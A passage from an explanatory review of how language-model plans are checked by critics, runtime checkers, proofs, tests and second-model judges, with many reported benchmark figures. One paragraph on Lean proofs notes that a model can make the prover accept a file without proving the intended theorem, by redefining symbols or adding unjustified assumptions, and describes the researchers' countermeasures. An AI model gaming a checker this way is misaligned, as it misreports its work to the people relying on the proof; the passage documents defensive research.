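The critics helped much less on the longest trips. Of 200 trips through ten cities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 8 alone and 15 with critics, while GPT-4o solved none alone and 6 with critics.

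Two of these tasks show that a critic can reject valid answers or accept plans that fall short of the goal. The calendar benchmark compared each answer with a single reference solution, although some problems had several valid ones. Used as a critic, this check would have rejected valid meeting times, so the researchers rewrote it to accept them all. In the task about friends, the goal is to meet as many people as possible, but the critic they describe only checks that each meeting can take place. It could therefore accept a plan for meeting two friends when it was possible to meet five.

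### Checking the reasoning while the model writes it

LLM-Modulo waits for a complete plan, which is wasteful if the model made its mistake thousands of words earlier, and too late if an agent has already acted on it. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, move the check into the reasoning itself. (Kambhampati is one of the co-authors.)

At regular intervals, the system makes a separate call to the model with the text so far and asks it to list the facts that the checkers need, such as the moves already made in a maze. The checkers are ordinary programs that run while the model continues to write. If one of them finds a violation, the system discards everything written since that point, inserts the checker's message and lets the model continue. After five corrections, the system stops and answers "No solution". It holds any tool call that would change something until the checkers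 return a result.

One rule for a shop's customer-service agent requires refunds for cancelled orders to go to the original payment source. When the agent tries to cancel an order, a checker compares the refund's destination with that source and blocks the cancellation if they differ. A stronger language model wrote this and the other checkers in advance from the shop's policy.

The largest gains came on 114 telecom support tasks from a benchmark called τ²-bench. These are the scores for Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, when it received all the customer's information at the start:

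| Checks in use | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the written policy | 42.1% |
| Plus rules found by studying the agent's runs | 71.1% |
| Plus required tool calls inferred from each request | 87.7% |

The full set of checks used slightly fewer tokens than no checks, probably because early corrections cut short unproductive reasoning. More than four-fifths of the improvement came from checks for rules that were not in the written policy. For example, the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB, so a sound checker for the written policy would have passed the wrong amount every time. Some of the gain may also come from fitting the extra rules to this benchmark.

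Bhat and colleagues also compared checking during the reasoning with checking only the final answer, using the same checkers and up to four attempts. Checking during the reasoning scored 97.9% versus 88.8% on mazes, 85.3% versus 74.8% on questions about maps, and 76.5% versus 64.0% on a programming benchmark.

The weak point is the step in which a model extracts facts from the reasoning, because a sound checker can still give the wrong verdict if it receives the wrong facts. Such errors were rare in these tests, affecting 0.04% of the maze states and none of about 14,600 tool calls. The researchers also worked out how much error the system can tolerate. Suppose reasoning that follows the rules has a chance δ of breaking one at the next step, and reasoning that has broken one has a chance γ of recovering by itself. In the long run, the share of steps that follow the rules is

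γ / (γ + δ).

With δ = 2% and γ = 1%, the long-run share of steps that follow the rules is 33%. If a checker catches a share β of the violations and its feedback repairs a share φ of those, the chance of recovery becomes βφ + (1 − β)γ. With β at 90% and φ at 60%, this is 54%, and the long-run share rises to 96%, provided there are no false alarms. Missed violations only reduce the benefit. False alarms can do harm, but only if the unnecessary feedback introduces errors into correct reasoning more often than the language model would go wrong on its own. This calculation assumes that the next step depends only on whether the current one follows the rules, which is a strong simplification for an agent with a long history.

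A vague policy makes false alarms more likely. On a safety benchmark, checkers raised the share of safe runs from 48.8% to 72.3%. But they strictly interpreted a rule against calling a tool before obtaining the necessary information, so they sometimes blocked calls in tasks that the agent could have completed safely.

On a harder benchmark of travel services, stronger models benefited less from the checks. The checks added 6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 4 for GPT-5.4 Mini and under 3 for GPT-5.4.

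### A gate between the plan and the robot

A much simpler check may be enough to stop impossible actions, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommended for agents. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a simulated household robot, written in about 250 lines of Python. The program tracks a few facts, such as where the robot is, what it is holding and which containers are open. Each type of action has preconditions. For example, picking something up requires an empty hand and an object that the robot has already found. If a plan has the robot take a potato from a closed fridge, the program rejects the action and returns the reason. The language model then rewrites only the remaining steps of that subgoal.

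Across four models and 38 tasks, the gate stopped 206 actions before they reached the simulated robot. For a planner that wrote each plan in one go, the share of steps the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. This is better evidence than a score from the gate's own rules, because the simulator doesn't use them. The gains were 8.1, 4.1 and 1.6 points for three more elaborate planning methods, which made fewer mistakes for the gate to catch, and none of these gains was statistically significant.

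On a separate household benchmark, the gate raised the executability score of plans by about 3.6 points for each of two small models but lowered it by 1.5 points for a larger one. It did not change how often the plans achieved their goals, as expected, because it checks whether each action is possible, not whether the final state satisfies the goal.

Checking the goal was harder than checking the actions. One automatic goal checker gave the benchmark's own reference plans a score of only 8%, so Bui and colleagues had two people, one of them an author, judge 72 results without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 53% of SAGE's results as successful, compared with 40% of those from plans written in one go.

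The gate runs without a language model and takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a small computer of the kind used in robots. When the researchers made one action fail partway through a task, SAGE rewrote only the failed subgoal and recovered with 1.18 model calls on average. Methods that rewrote the whole remaining plan recovered just as often but needed between 2.87 and 3.71 calls.

### Does detailed feedback help more than it did?

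In the 2024 experiments with GPT-4, telling the model exactly what was wrong helped in Blocksworld but made little difference in three other domains. Later that year, Gundawar and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini on the calendar task. Rejecting an answer without explanation worked consistently worse than listing all the conflicts, but naming only the first conflict worked about as well as the full list.

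Other changes had larger effects than the amount of detail. When GPT-4o-mini proposed several meeting times in each round instead of one, its score after ten rounds rose from 61.6% to 87.4%. This agrees with the earlier finding that much of the benefit comes from having more guesses to filter. On TravelPlanner, a program also deleted any accommodation the critics had ruled out, so the model could not choose it again. GPT-4o's score rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing. GPT-4o apparently did better when a program acted on the feedback than when the model had to keep track of it.

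In November 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, tested feedback that identifies the cause of a failure as well as its location. VAL first finds the failed action. A second program then uses causal links, the records from partial-order planning of which step supplies each condition, to sort the failure into one of three types:

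- Nothing in the plan supplies the condition.
- A step supplies it, but too late.
- Another step makes it false before the plan needs it.

For the bad three-block plan, VAL would report the failure at step 5, and the second program would trace it to stacking A on B. The fairly obvious repair is then to move the two actions on B ahead of the two on A.

The researchers trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model to write plans and another to make such local repairs. On 480 tasks in eight domains, 392 of the first plans (81.7%) were valid. Three rounds of repair raised the total to 409, 424 and then 436 (90.8%). Without this training, the same base model scored only about two points higher when it criticised its own plans than when it reasoned step by step to a single answer.

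They also trained models to respond to the diagnosis in other ways. Local repairs fixed 44 of the 88 invalid plans, rewriting the whole list of actions fixed 32, and rewriting both the reasoning and the plan fixed 35. With only 88 plans, these differences are suggestive but not conclusive.

Detailed feedback therefore probably helps more now, at least for a model trained to use it. But all three revision methods received comparable feedback. Liu and colleagues did not test a model that was told only that its plan was wrong, or one that simply started again, the comparisons that made the GPT-4 experiments informative. Some of the 44 repairs might have come from the extra attempts alone. The *interwhen* results suggest that the timing of feedback matters too, since the same checkers were more useful during the reasoning than after it.

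### Proving a program once instead of checking every plan

All of these systems have to check each new plan. If a model instead writes a program that produces plans for a whole domain, one proof about the program can cover every plan it produces. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 domains in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*. They used Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Like Isabelle, Lean uses a small core program to check every proof.

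One of their domains is Spanner, which also appeared in the competition study. A simple strategy there is to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate and then use a different one for each nut. The researchers gave the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, most of what surrounds the proof:

- **The rules.** A conventional program translates the PDDL domain file into Lean.
- **The tasks to cover.** Hand-written constraints define which tasks count as valid. In Spanner, there must be at least as many spanners as nuts, the path must not loop, and the goal must be to tighten all the nuts.
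- **Invariants.** These are facts that stay true throughout any plan, such as that each nut is either loose or tightened. The model had to prove that every action preserves them.
- **A strategy.** The researchers took an outline for each domain from an earlier study, checked it and corrected it where necessary.

GPT-5.6 Sol then turned the strategy into a Lean program called "solve". VAL checked the program's plans on six small tasks, and the model revised the code if any of them failed. Finally, the model had to prove this theorem:

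For every initial state s and goal g that meet the constraints, each action in solve(s, g) is possible in the state left by the actions before it, and the final state satisfies g.

This extends the definition of a valid plan to all the valid tasks in a domain. There are infinitely many such tasks, so no set of tests could cover them all.

A model can sometimes get Lean to accept a file without proving the intended theorem, for example by redefining a symbol or adding an unjustified assumption. The researchers therefore rejected any code that changed how Lean reads later lines and required the theorem to appear exactly as they had written it. They also allowed only Lean's standard axioms and rebuilt each finished proof from scratch in a separate checker.

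GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a complete proof for each of seven domains in at most four attempts. For the others, it replied that the proof was too complex to write in one go. The researchers let it sketch the proof as a series of smaller statements and repair them one by one, which worked for every remaining domain except Transport. The table shows how many definitions, lemmas and theorems the model wrote for each proof, in addition to the 65 to 293 it received.

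| Domain | Method | Model calls for the proof | Statements written | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | All at once | 3 | 9 | 9 min |
| Ferry | All at once | 3 | 7 | 12 min |
| Hiking | All at once | 2 | 16 | 12 min |
| Delivery | All at once | 3 | 15 | 13 min |
| Grippers | All at once | 3 | 23 | 13 min |
| Logistics | All at once | 3 | 46 | 20 min |
| Satellite | All at once | 4 | 17 | 27 min |
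| Miconic | Step by step | 11 | 27 | 25 min |
| Blocksworld | Step by step | 24 | 42 | 30 min |
| Goldminer | Step by step | 36 | 71 | 47 min |
| Spanner | Step by step | 36 | 46 | 49 min |
| Rovers | Step by step | 45 | 66 | 54 min |
| Transport | Step by step | – | – | No proof |

A simple strategy can be hard to prove correct. The strategy for Spanner can be stated in one sentence, but its proof took 46 statements and 36 calls. The program for Transport solved all the easy and medium tasks from the 2023 planning competition, so it may well be correct for every task, but this is unknown without a proof.

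When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate plan for each task in the competition study, it solved only about a third of the Rovers tasks. The proved program can solve every Rovers task that meets the constraints, given enough time and memory. The comparison favors the program because GPT-5.6 Sol started from a strategy that people had checked. Still, it suggests that asking a model for a program can be far more reliable than asking it for a separate plan for each task when a general strategy exists.

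The proof also has limits. It covers only tasks that meet the hand-written constraints, so a constraint that is too strict leaves out tasks users might care about. If the constraints contradicted each other, no task would meet them, and the theorem would be true of any program. The argument that the translation from PDDL preserves the rules is on paper rather than in Lean, and the converter is ordinary Python. The theorem also does not limit the length of the plans or the time needed to find them, so a program that slowly tried every possible sequence of actions could satisfy it. Someone who wants to rely on the result can skip the proof and the program, but has to read the domain file and the constraints.

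### Search code that passes its tests

Many problems have no PDDL file and no one available who is willing to write constraints in Lean. *Automating Thought of Search*, a paper by Cao, Katz and colleagues from the 2026 ICAPS planning conference, describes a less demanding method called AutoToS. The model writes two short Python functions for a whole domain. One lists the states that can follow from a given state, and the other tests whether a state satisfies the goal. A standard search algorithm then uses these functions to find plans without calling the model again, much as Fast Downward uses a PDDL file.

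If the successor function lists only states that a permitted action can reach, and the goal test accepts only goal states, every solution the search finds is valid. If the functions also miss no reachable state and no goal, an exhaustive search that finds no solution shows that none exists. AutoToS looks for violations of these conditions with a small number of tests. In the Game of 24, for instance, the goal test should accept a state containing only 24 and reject one containing 24 and 1. An optional quick test looks for obviously wrong moves, such as an operation in this game that doesn't leave exactly one number fewer. When a test fails, the model receives the failing example and corrects its code.

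The researchers tried five models on five domains and repeated each experiment five times. With the quick tests, GPT-4o's final code solved every problem in four domains and an average of 93% of those in Sokoban. GPT-4o needed two to six calls per domain, about as many as in an earlier version where a human expert gave the feedback.

Code can pass all the tests and still be wrong. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a Sokoban function that checked for walls but not for other boxes, so it could push one box into a square that another already occupied. A quick test that no two objects share a square would have caught the error immediately. Without it, the code passed every test but solved none of the problems.

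In Blocksworld, several models wrote code that didn't check that the hand was empty before unstacking a block. If the hand is holding B when it unstacks C, C replaces B in the hand, and B disappears from the state. Further feedback often led the models to correct this, but the quick test for Blocksworld can't detect it. That test compares the number of clear blocks with the number of blocks on the table, and these stay equal when B disappears because each remaining tower still has one top and one bottom. Llama 3.1 405B's code solved only 86% of the Blocksworld problems on average even after it passed every test, possibly because of errors like this one.

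Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, so they validate every solution separately. For Blocksworld and Sokoban, they translate each solution into PDDL and replay it with VAL. Because VAL rejects invalid plans, faulty search code can only reduce the number of problems solved. Without this check, Llama's Sokoban program could have passed the tests and still returned plans that push one box into another.

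## Plans checked against rules a model wrote

VAL rejects a Sokoban plan that pushes one box into another only if the PDDL file forbids that move. People wrote the rules in most of the tests so far, but few robot users can write PDDL. Some designers therefore have a language model translate the user's request into formal rules, and a sound checker then applies whatever the model wrote.

Suppose a user tells a robot to clean the kitchen and to enter only empty rooms, but Anna is in the kitchen.

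| Action | Preconditions the user meant | Preconditions the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| go to the door of a room | robot in the hall | robot in the hall |
| enter a room | robot at the door, nobody in the room | robot at the door |
| clean a room | robot in the room | robot in the room |

VAL accepts the plan "go to the kitchen door, enter the kitchen, clean the kitchen" because it is valid under the model's rules, but the user would reject it at the second step.

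The description of the starting situation can also be wrong, since the checker treats unlisted facts as false. If the description lists occupied rooms and the model omits the kitchen, the kitchen counts as empty and a bad plan passes. If it lists empty rooms instead, omitting one makes the checker reject a plan the user would have liked.

### Two drafts of one request

One possible safeguard is to translate the request twice and compare the results. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) built such a system for farm robots. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the robot's mission, and another, which has not seen the mission, writes the requirements it should meet.

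The requirements are in linear temporal logic, which describes how facts change from one moment to the next. F p means that p is true at some moment, and X p that it is true at the next one. The formula p U q means that q becomes true at some moment and p is true at every moment before that. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the cleaning request becomes

F clean ∧ ((¬enter ∨ empty) U done).

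The first part requires the robot to clean the kitchen at some point. The second requires that, until the job is done, the robot enters the kitchen only when it is empty. If the translator wrote only "F clean", the bad plan would pass the check.

An orchard mission from the study asks the robot to go to the northernmost tree and measure the temperature. It should then take a CO₂ reading if the temperature is below 30 °C and a thermal picture otherwise. With shorter names, Claude's formula was

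move ∧ X(measure ∧ X((cool ∧ X co2) ∨ (¬cool ∧ X picture))).

The system works as follows:

1. Both copies of Claude receive the request, a list of the robot's possible actions and a map of the farm. They write their drafts separately.
2. The system compares only how many tasks each draft contains. Zuzuárregui and Carpin found that sharing anything more biased the drafts.
3. A program called Spot generates example runs that satisfy the formula. GPT-5 judges whether these runs match the request, though a person could do this instead. If they don't match, Claude rewrites the formula.
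4. SPIN, a model checker, explores every possible run of the mission and looks for one that violates the formula. If it finds one, Claude rewrites the mission.

The researchers tried 14 missions five times each and allowed up to ten retries per mission. An attempt counted as a success if the models agreed, SPIN found no violation and the mission did what the user wanted. A rejection at step 3 or 4 counted as a conflict.

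| Requests | Successful attempts | Conflicts | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording, such as "below 30 °C" | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Looser wording, such as "low" | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Farmers' own requests | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison catches some misreadings. One request asked for two CO₂ readings "of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings in total or two per tree. GPT-5 rejected the example runs, and Claude corrected the formula. But the results don't separate failed attempts that the system rejected from wrong missions that it approved, and the number of wrong approvals is the important one for an audit.

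### When both drafts leave out the same thing

If each draft omits a given condition 10% of the time and the omissions are independent, both drafts omit it 1% of the time. If the same feature of the request causes both omissions, both drafts could omit it as much as 10% of the time. The drafts in *As You Wish* come from the same model, request and background files, so their omissions are probably not independent.

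GPT-5 is a different model, but it would have difficulty detecting an omission because Spot builds its example runs from the facts in the formula. If the formula leaves out whether the kitchen is empty, the runs do too, and GPT-5 has to detect the omission without any cue from them.

This seems to have happened when a farmer asked the robot to plant a row 300 feet long in a field that measures only about 285 by 275 feet. Claude had these measurements. Zuzuárregui and Carpin describe the request as a limitation of their system, because the robot would have to leave the field. Yet their results include a mission to plant 300 feet of long beans, with five successes in five attempts and no conflicts. If this is the same request, as the wording suggests, neither draft accounted for the field's edge, so comparing them could not reveal the problem. Zuzuárregui and Carpin propose adding constraints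 that apply to every mission. A person could write "inside the field U done" once, though SPIN could check it only if the description of the mission tracked the robot's position.

The system can also damage a correct mission. Once GPT-5 has approved the formula, the system treats any conflict with it as an error in the mission. If the formula contains a condition the user never wanted, Claude has to rewrite the correct mission until it satisfies that formula.

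*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system in which the robot's designer supplies the safety rules and the model writes only the robot's program. The model checker considers every combination of sensor readings at every step. If the designer has included the empty-room rule, the checker rejects a program that enters a room without first checking it, even if the room happens to be empty. A misreading by the model can't weaken the rules, but the designer has to think of them in advance.

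### A human-written domain and a model-written map

A person can also write one of the PDDL files and have the model write the other. Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a Sokoban domain file that a person had written and checked. For each corridor, the model wrote only the problem file, which lists the squares, the positions of the player and the box, and the goal. A parser checked the file, and a planner such as Fast Downward solved the problem. If something went wrong, the model received the error message and could try again, with a limit of three failed attempts.

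Impossible moves can't occur in this system, because the planner follows the human-written rules. Syntax errors were rare, with seven in 320 runs. The other main failure was a well-formed file that described the wrong corridor. If the real corridor has 60 squares and the file has 57, the planner returns a correct plan for 57 squares, and the box stops short of its target. VAL would accept this plan if given the same file. Errors were especially common on vertical corridors, where each square is on its own line of text.

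A short program could have converted these maps without error, which suggests giving the model as little to translate as possible. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, take this approach to testing video games. An expert writes the domain file once per game, the initial state comes directly from the game, and the model translates only the tester's goal.

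| System | People or programs supply | The model writes | An error that the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuzuárregui and Carpin | Possible actions, farm map | Mission and requirements | A condition missing from both drafts |
| Yang and colleagues | Safety rules, robot functions | Robot program | A rule that the designer forgot |
| Monti and colleagues | Rules of movement | Map and goal | A wrong map |
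| Balyo and colleagues | Rules and initial state | Goal | A goal that the tester did not mean |

Balyo and colleagues tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals written by employees of their company, most of whom had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the facts in the domain file, and the right answer for those was to say so. The models handled 92–96% of the goals correctly, but each wrote a PDDL goal for between two and four of the 45 that could not be expressed. A planner would then pursue something the tester had not asked for, and the plan would not show that the goal had changed. These errors were much more common before the prompt listed possible reasons for refusing.

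### How often a well-formed file is wrong

Measuring this rate requires deciding whether two files describe the same task, even when they word it differently. In the three-block task, the goal "A on B, B on C" already implies that C is on the table, A is clear and the hand is empty, so a file that also lists these three facts has the same meaning. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that adds all such implied facts to both goals. It then turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, and checks whether the objects can be matched so that the two graphs are identical. They proved that a file passes this test exactly when it is equivalent to the reference, and made the test fast for three domains, including Blocksworld.

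A PDDL parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's files, and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right task. That last figure overstates how badly GPT-4o misunderstood the descriptions, because many files declared object types that the domain file didn't use. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

Newer models do far better on the Planetarium domains, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, still used the earlier figures in August 2026 to call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave three models up to 60 Planetarium tasks each, along with the correct domain file. Their system accepted a problem file if it followed the domain's rules, a planner solved it, VAL approved the plan and a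 language model judged the file faithful to the description. Otherwise, the model that wrote the file could revise it up to twice.

| Model | Worked example in prompt | Accepted | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 100% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 100% | 100% |
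| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 100% | 100% |

Without an example, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 60 files. VAL approved plans for 39 of them, but only 16 of the 60 described the right task, so at least 23 of the approved plans solved a different task than the one described. The reviewing model cut the accepted files to 30, of which at least 14 were still wrong. Four of GPT-5.5's 59 files were wrong, and all four were accepted. Claude Opus 4.7 had no wrong files, though a perfect score on 60 tasks is still compatible with an error rate of about 5%. The descriptions also stay close to PDDL, often stating one fact per sentence, whereas a real user would leave more out.

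Rosa and colleagues had no equivalence test for tasks with durations and quantities, so they checked whether each file listed the same objects, facts, goal and quantity to optimise as the reference, ignoring differences in names. Their system accepted 93–100% of the files from the two stronger models, but only 7–25% matched the reference. The true error rate is probably much lower than this gap suggests, because the comparison can reject equivalent files. On the Planetarium tasks, 14 of the 60 files that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote without a worked example failed this comparison, although all 60 were equivalent to the reference.

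The reviewing model added little protection. The researchers checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. It accepted nine of 17 faithful files (t = 53%) and three of seven unfaithful ones (f = 43%), so its approval was only weak evidence that a file was faithful. Bad feedback can also spoil good files. In one set of 60 tasks from other domains, 40 of GPT-4.1-mini's first files matched the reference exactly, but only 34 did after revision.

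### Testing a specification by changing its numbers

All these measurements need a correct reference file, which a user with a new request doesn't have. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, look for errors without one. They study problems such as finding the cheapest way to make a set of deliveries. A language model turns a description of the problem into equations, and a conventional solver finds the best answer.

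Their method relies on the fact that each number in the description has a role, such as a cost, a requirement or a limit. The role determines how the best answer may change when the number changes. The main tests are these:

- **Direction.** Raising a limit must never make the best answer worse. In one faulty model, raising the budget from 200 to 401 increased the lowest possible cost from 3,540 to 3,890.
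- **Extreme limits.** If the correct problem becomes impossible when a limit is set to zero, the model's version must become impossible too.
- **Prohibitive prices.** Making an activity extremely expensive must have the same result as banning it.
- **Zero requirements.** If nothing has to be done and every activity costs money, the lowest cost must be zero.
- **Exchange.** If two activities play the same part in the problem, swapping all their numbers must leave the best answer unchanged.

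The exchange test can find errors that the others miss. Suppose a firm has to deliver 100 parcels. A van trip costs $10 and carries 20 parcels, and a truck trip costs $30 and carries 50. Five van trips are cheapest, at $50. A faulty model multiplies the van's cost by ten, so it chooses two truck trips for $60. Its answers still change sensibly when any single number changes. But if the van and the truck swap costs and capacities, the faulty model multiplies the van's new $30 cost by ten and chooses five truck trips at $10 each. Its lowest total cost has changed from $60 to $50, which can't happen in a correct model because the same two options are still available under swapped names.

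Each test states something that must be true of every correct model, so a failure proves the model is wrong, provided the roles of the numbers are right. The tests flagged none of 326 correct models. An earlier method flagged 54.9% of them because it raised an alarm whenever an extreme change to a number barely affected the answer. Correct models often fail that test because the limit being changed wasn't restricting anything. If a warehouse is half empty, for example, more space doesn't help.

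Li and Hai then made 6,947 faulty models, each by adding one error to a correct model. The tests detected 44.5% of these with a correct list of the problem's constraints and 29.2% without it.

| Error | Detected with a reference list | Detected without one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising instead of minimising | 100% | 100% |
| Constraint in the wrong direction | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0% |
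| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Everything to be optimised doubled | 0% | 0% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0% | 0% |

The researchers had predicted the zeros mathematically. Doubling every cost doesn't change which plan is cheapest, so missing that error is harmless. A redundant constraint has no effect in any of the tested situations, though it might matter in others.

The zero for missing constraints is more serious because the cleaning example has this error. Without a reference list, the tests can only check the constraints that the model wrote. One could apply the same idea to the robot by marking the kitchen as occupied and checking that the plan becomes invalid, but someone would first have to know that occupancy matters.

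The guarantee against false alarms also weakens when a language model has to work out the role of each number. On one benchmark, the tests flagged 155 of 562 models that had given the right answer. Li and Hai traced 119 of these flags to mislabelled roles, such as a rate per unit labelled as a requirement. The other 36 models contained errors and had reached the right answer by luck. Skipping a test whenever a number's label disagreed with its use in the model reduced the 155 flags to 13, but also reduced the share of wrong models caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

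### Learning the rules from labelled examples

People often find it easier to recognise a bad result than to write down the rule it breaks. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, use such judgements to build a checker. Their system starts with a collection of model outputs labelled correct or incorrect, and a language model writes up to three small sets of Python checks. The system then repeats these steps 20 times:

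1. It chooses a promising set, favouring sets that agree with the labels, contain few checks and have not had many revisions.
2. The model looks at examples that the set wrongly accepted or rejected, and diagnoses the cause.
3. The model writes up to three revised sets, and the system scores them on the labelled outputs.

The final sets contain one to six checks. The checks are ordinary programs, but another call to a language model extracts the information they need from each output. If the extraction goes wrong, the same output could get a different verdict.

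Pezeshkpour and Hruschka trained the checks on GPT-4.1's answers, then applied them to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a checker's verdicts of a given kind that are right with the share of the cases of that kind that it finds.

| Task | Checks written by | First set | After search | On Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
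| Function calls | GPT-5.4 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| Function calls | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| Following instructions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |
| Programming | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 41.2 |

Some of the large gains start from checkers that were probably useless because they rejected every answer. The published scores are consistent with an average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones. GPT-4.1 solved 36.7% of the mathematics problems, so a checker that rejected everything would score 0 on the correct answers and 2 × 0.633 / 1.633 = 77.5% on the incorrect ones, for an average of 38.8. Three of the five models' first sets of rules scored exactly 38.8. Claude Haiku 4.5's programming score of 37.8 is also about what a checker that rejected everything would get, and the search did not improve it.

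The fall from 85.1 to 49.7 on function calls may have the same explanation. Four of the five first sets also scored exactly 49.7 on Gemini's answers, which suggests that GPT-5.4's final set gave every answer the same verdict. The scores after search are also biased upward, because the system measured them on the labelled answers it had used to choose the checks. The scores on Gemini's answers are a better guide, although Gemini answered the same questions.

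The checks were still useful as tools. When GPT-4.1 could run them on a draft before answering, its score rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on following instructions and from 36.7% to 43.3% on mathematics. The gain on function calls was only 1.6 points.

Labelled examples can reveal a missing rule that Li and Hai's tests would not catch without a reference list. If someone has marked a run as wrong because the robot entered an occupied room, the search may add that condition to match the label. Without a labelled run that includes an occupied room, the search may leave the condition out, because the checks already match every label without it.

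## A second language model as the checker

Informal plans, such as those for moving an office or reorganising a hospital ward, rarely come with a PDDL file or enough labelled examples to build a checker. People who want to check such a plan often ask a second language model whether it will work. The value of the answer depends on how often that model accepts valid and invalid plans, and on what share of the plans are valid. Researchers have measured these rates far more often for puzzles, exam questions and code than for informal plans, so most of the evidence is indirect.

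### Checking answers from the same family

Lu and colleagues compared 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems. Three sets were synthetic (logic formulas, Sudokus and matrix products), two were school and competition mathematics, and four tested knowledge or common sense. None contained plans. One model, the solver, answered each problem, and a checker model reasoned about the answer and then labelled it correct or incorrect. For each pair of solver and checker, they calculated the verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers the checker accepted minus the solver's overall accuracy.

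This gain predicts how much a system will improve if it keeps asking for new answers until the checker accepts one. The researchers tested this by running that procedure with every pairing of 12 models. The actual improvement followed the predicted one, much more closely with ten attempts than with three.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from a checker in the same family, such as a larger Qwen3 model, and most from a checker in a different family. Better solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The more similar the wording of two models' solutions, the more often one model accepted the other's mistakes.

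Lu and colleagues suspect that newer reasoning models gain little from checking their own solutions because they already check while solving. A model that missed a mistake the first time may well miss it again. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation is plausible, but these four families differ in many other ways, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

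Part of the pattern may arise simply because weaker solvers have more room to improve. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, however good the checker is. A strong model that checks its own answers is checking a strong solver, but many of the solvers it checks from other families are weaker, and their mistakes are probably easier to see. Comparing several checkers on the same solver's answers would help separate these effects from a real bias towards familiar reasoning.

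Gains were also larger in mathematics, logic and Sudoku than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as producing it. Checking a plan for an office move involves both logic and facts. A reviewer can work out from the plan alone that the movers arrive before anyone has packed, but it needs information about the building to detect that the server rack won't fit in the lift.

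### Retrying until a plan passes

When a checker rejects a plan, many systems ask for another, which gives the checker a new chance to accept a bad one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this problem with short programming tasks. They accepted a program if it passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to find the accepted programs that should have failed. Their checker was a set of tests rather than a language model, but the argument applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

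For any one task, an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one accepted on the first, because neither the solver nor the checker improves between attempts. A larger share of the weaker models' programs passed the ordinary tests but failed the full set. Some of these models' accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries could have made them as accurate.

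Across many tasks, the easy ones leave the loop first, as in the self-critique experiments, so later acceptances are worse than early ones. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks are easy, with 80% of attempts valid, and 40 are hard, with 2% valid. The checker accepts every valid plan and 10% of invalid ones. These are the expected numbers of plans it accepts in each round:

| Attempt | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans accepted | Valid share |
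|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8 | 5.1 | 91% |
| 2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 72% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 24% |

By the fourth attempt, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and most of the accepted plans are wrong. Most of the programming tasks were likewise either very easy or very hard for a given model.

The best number of attempts depends on how harmful a mistake is. If accepting a valid plan gains 1 point and accepting an invalid one loses 4, the expected value of an acceptance is q − 4(1 − q), where q is the chance that the plan is valid. This is positive only when q is above 80%, so in the example it is best to stop after one attempt. In the programming experiment, with the same ratio of loss to gain, it was best to stop after at most five attempts for all four models shown, even ignoring computing time. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. The false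 positive rate rose quickly for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

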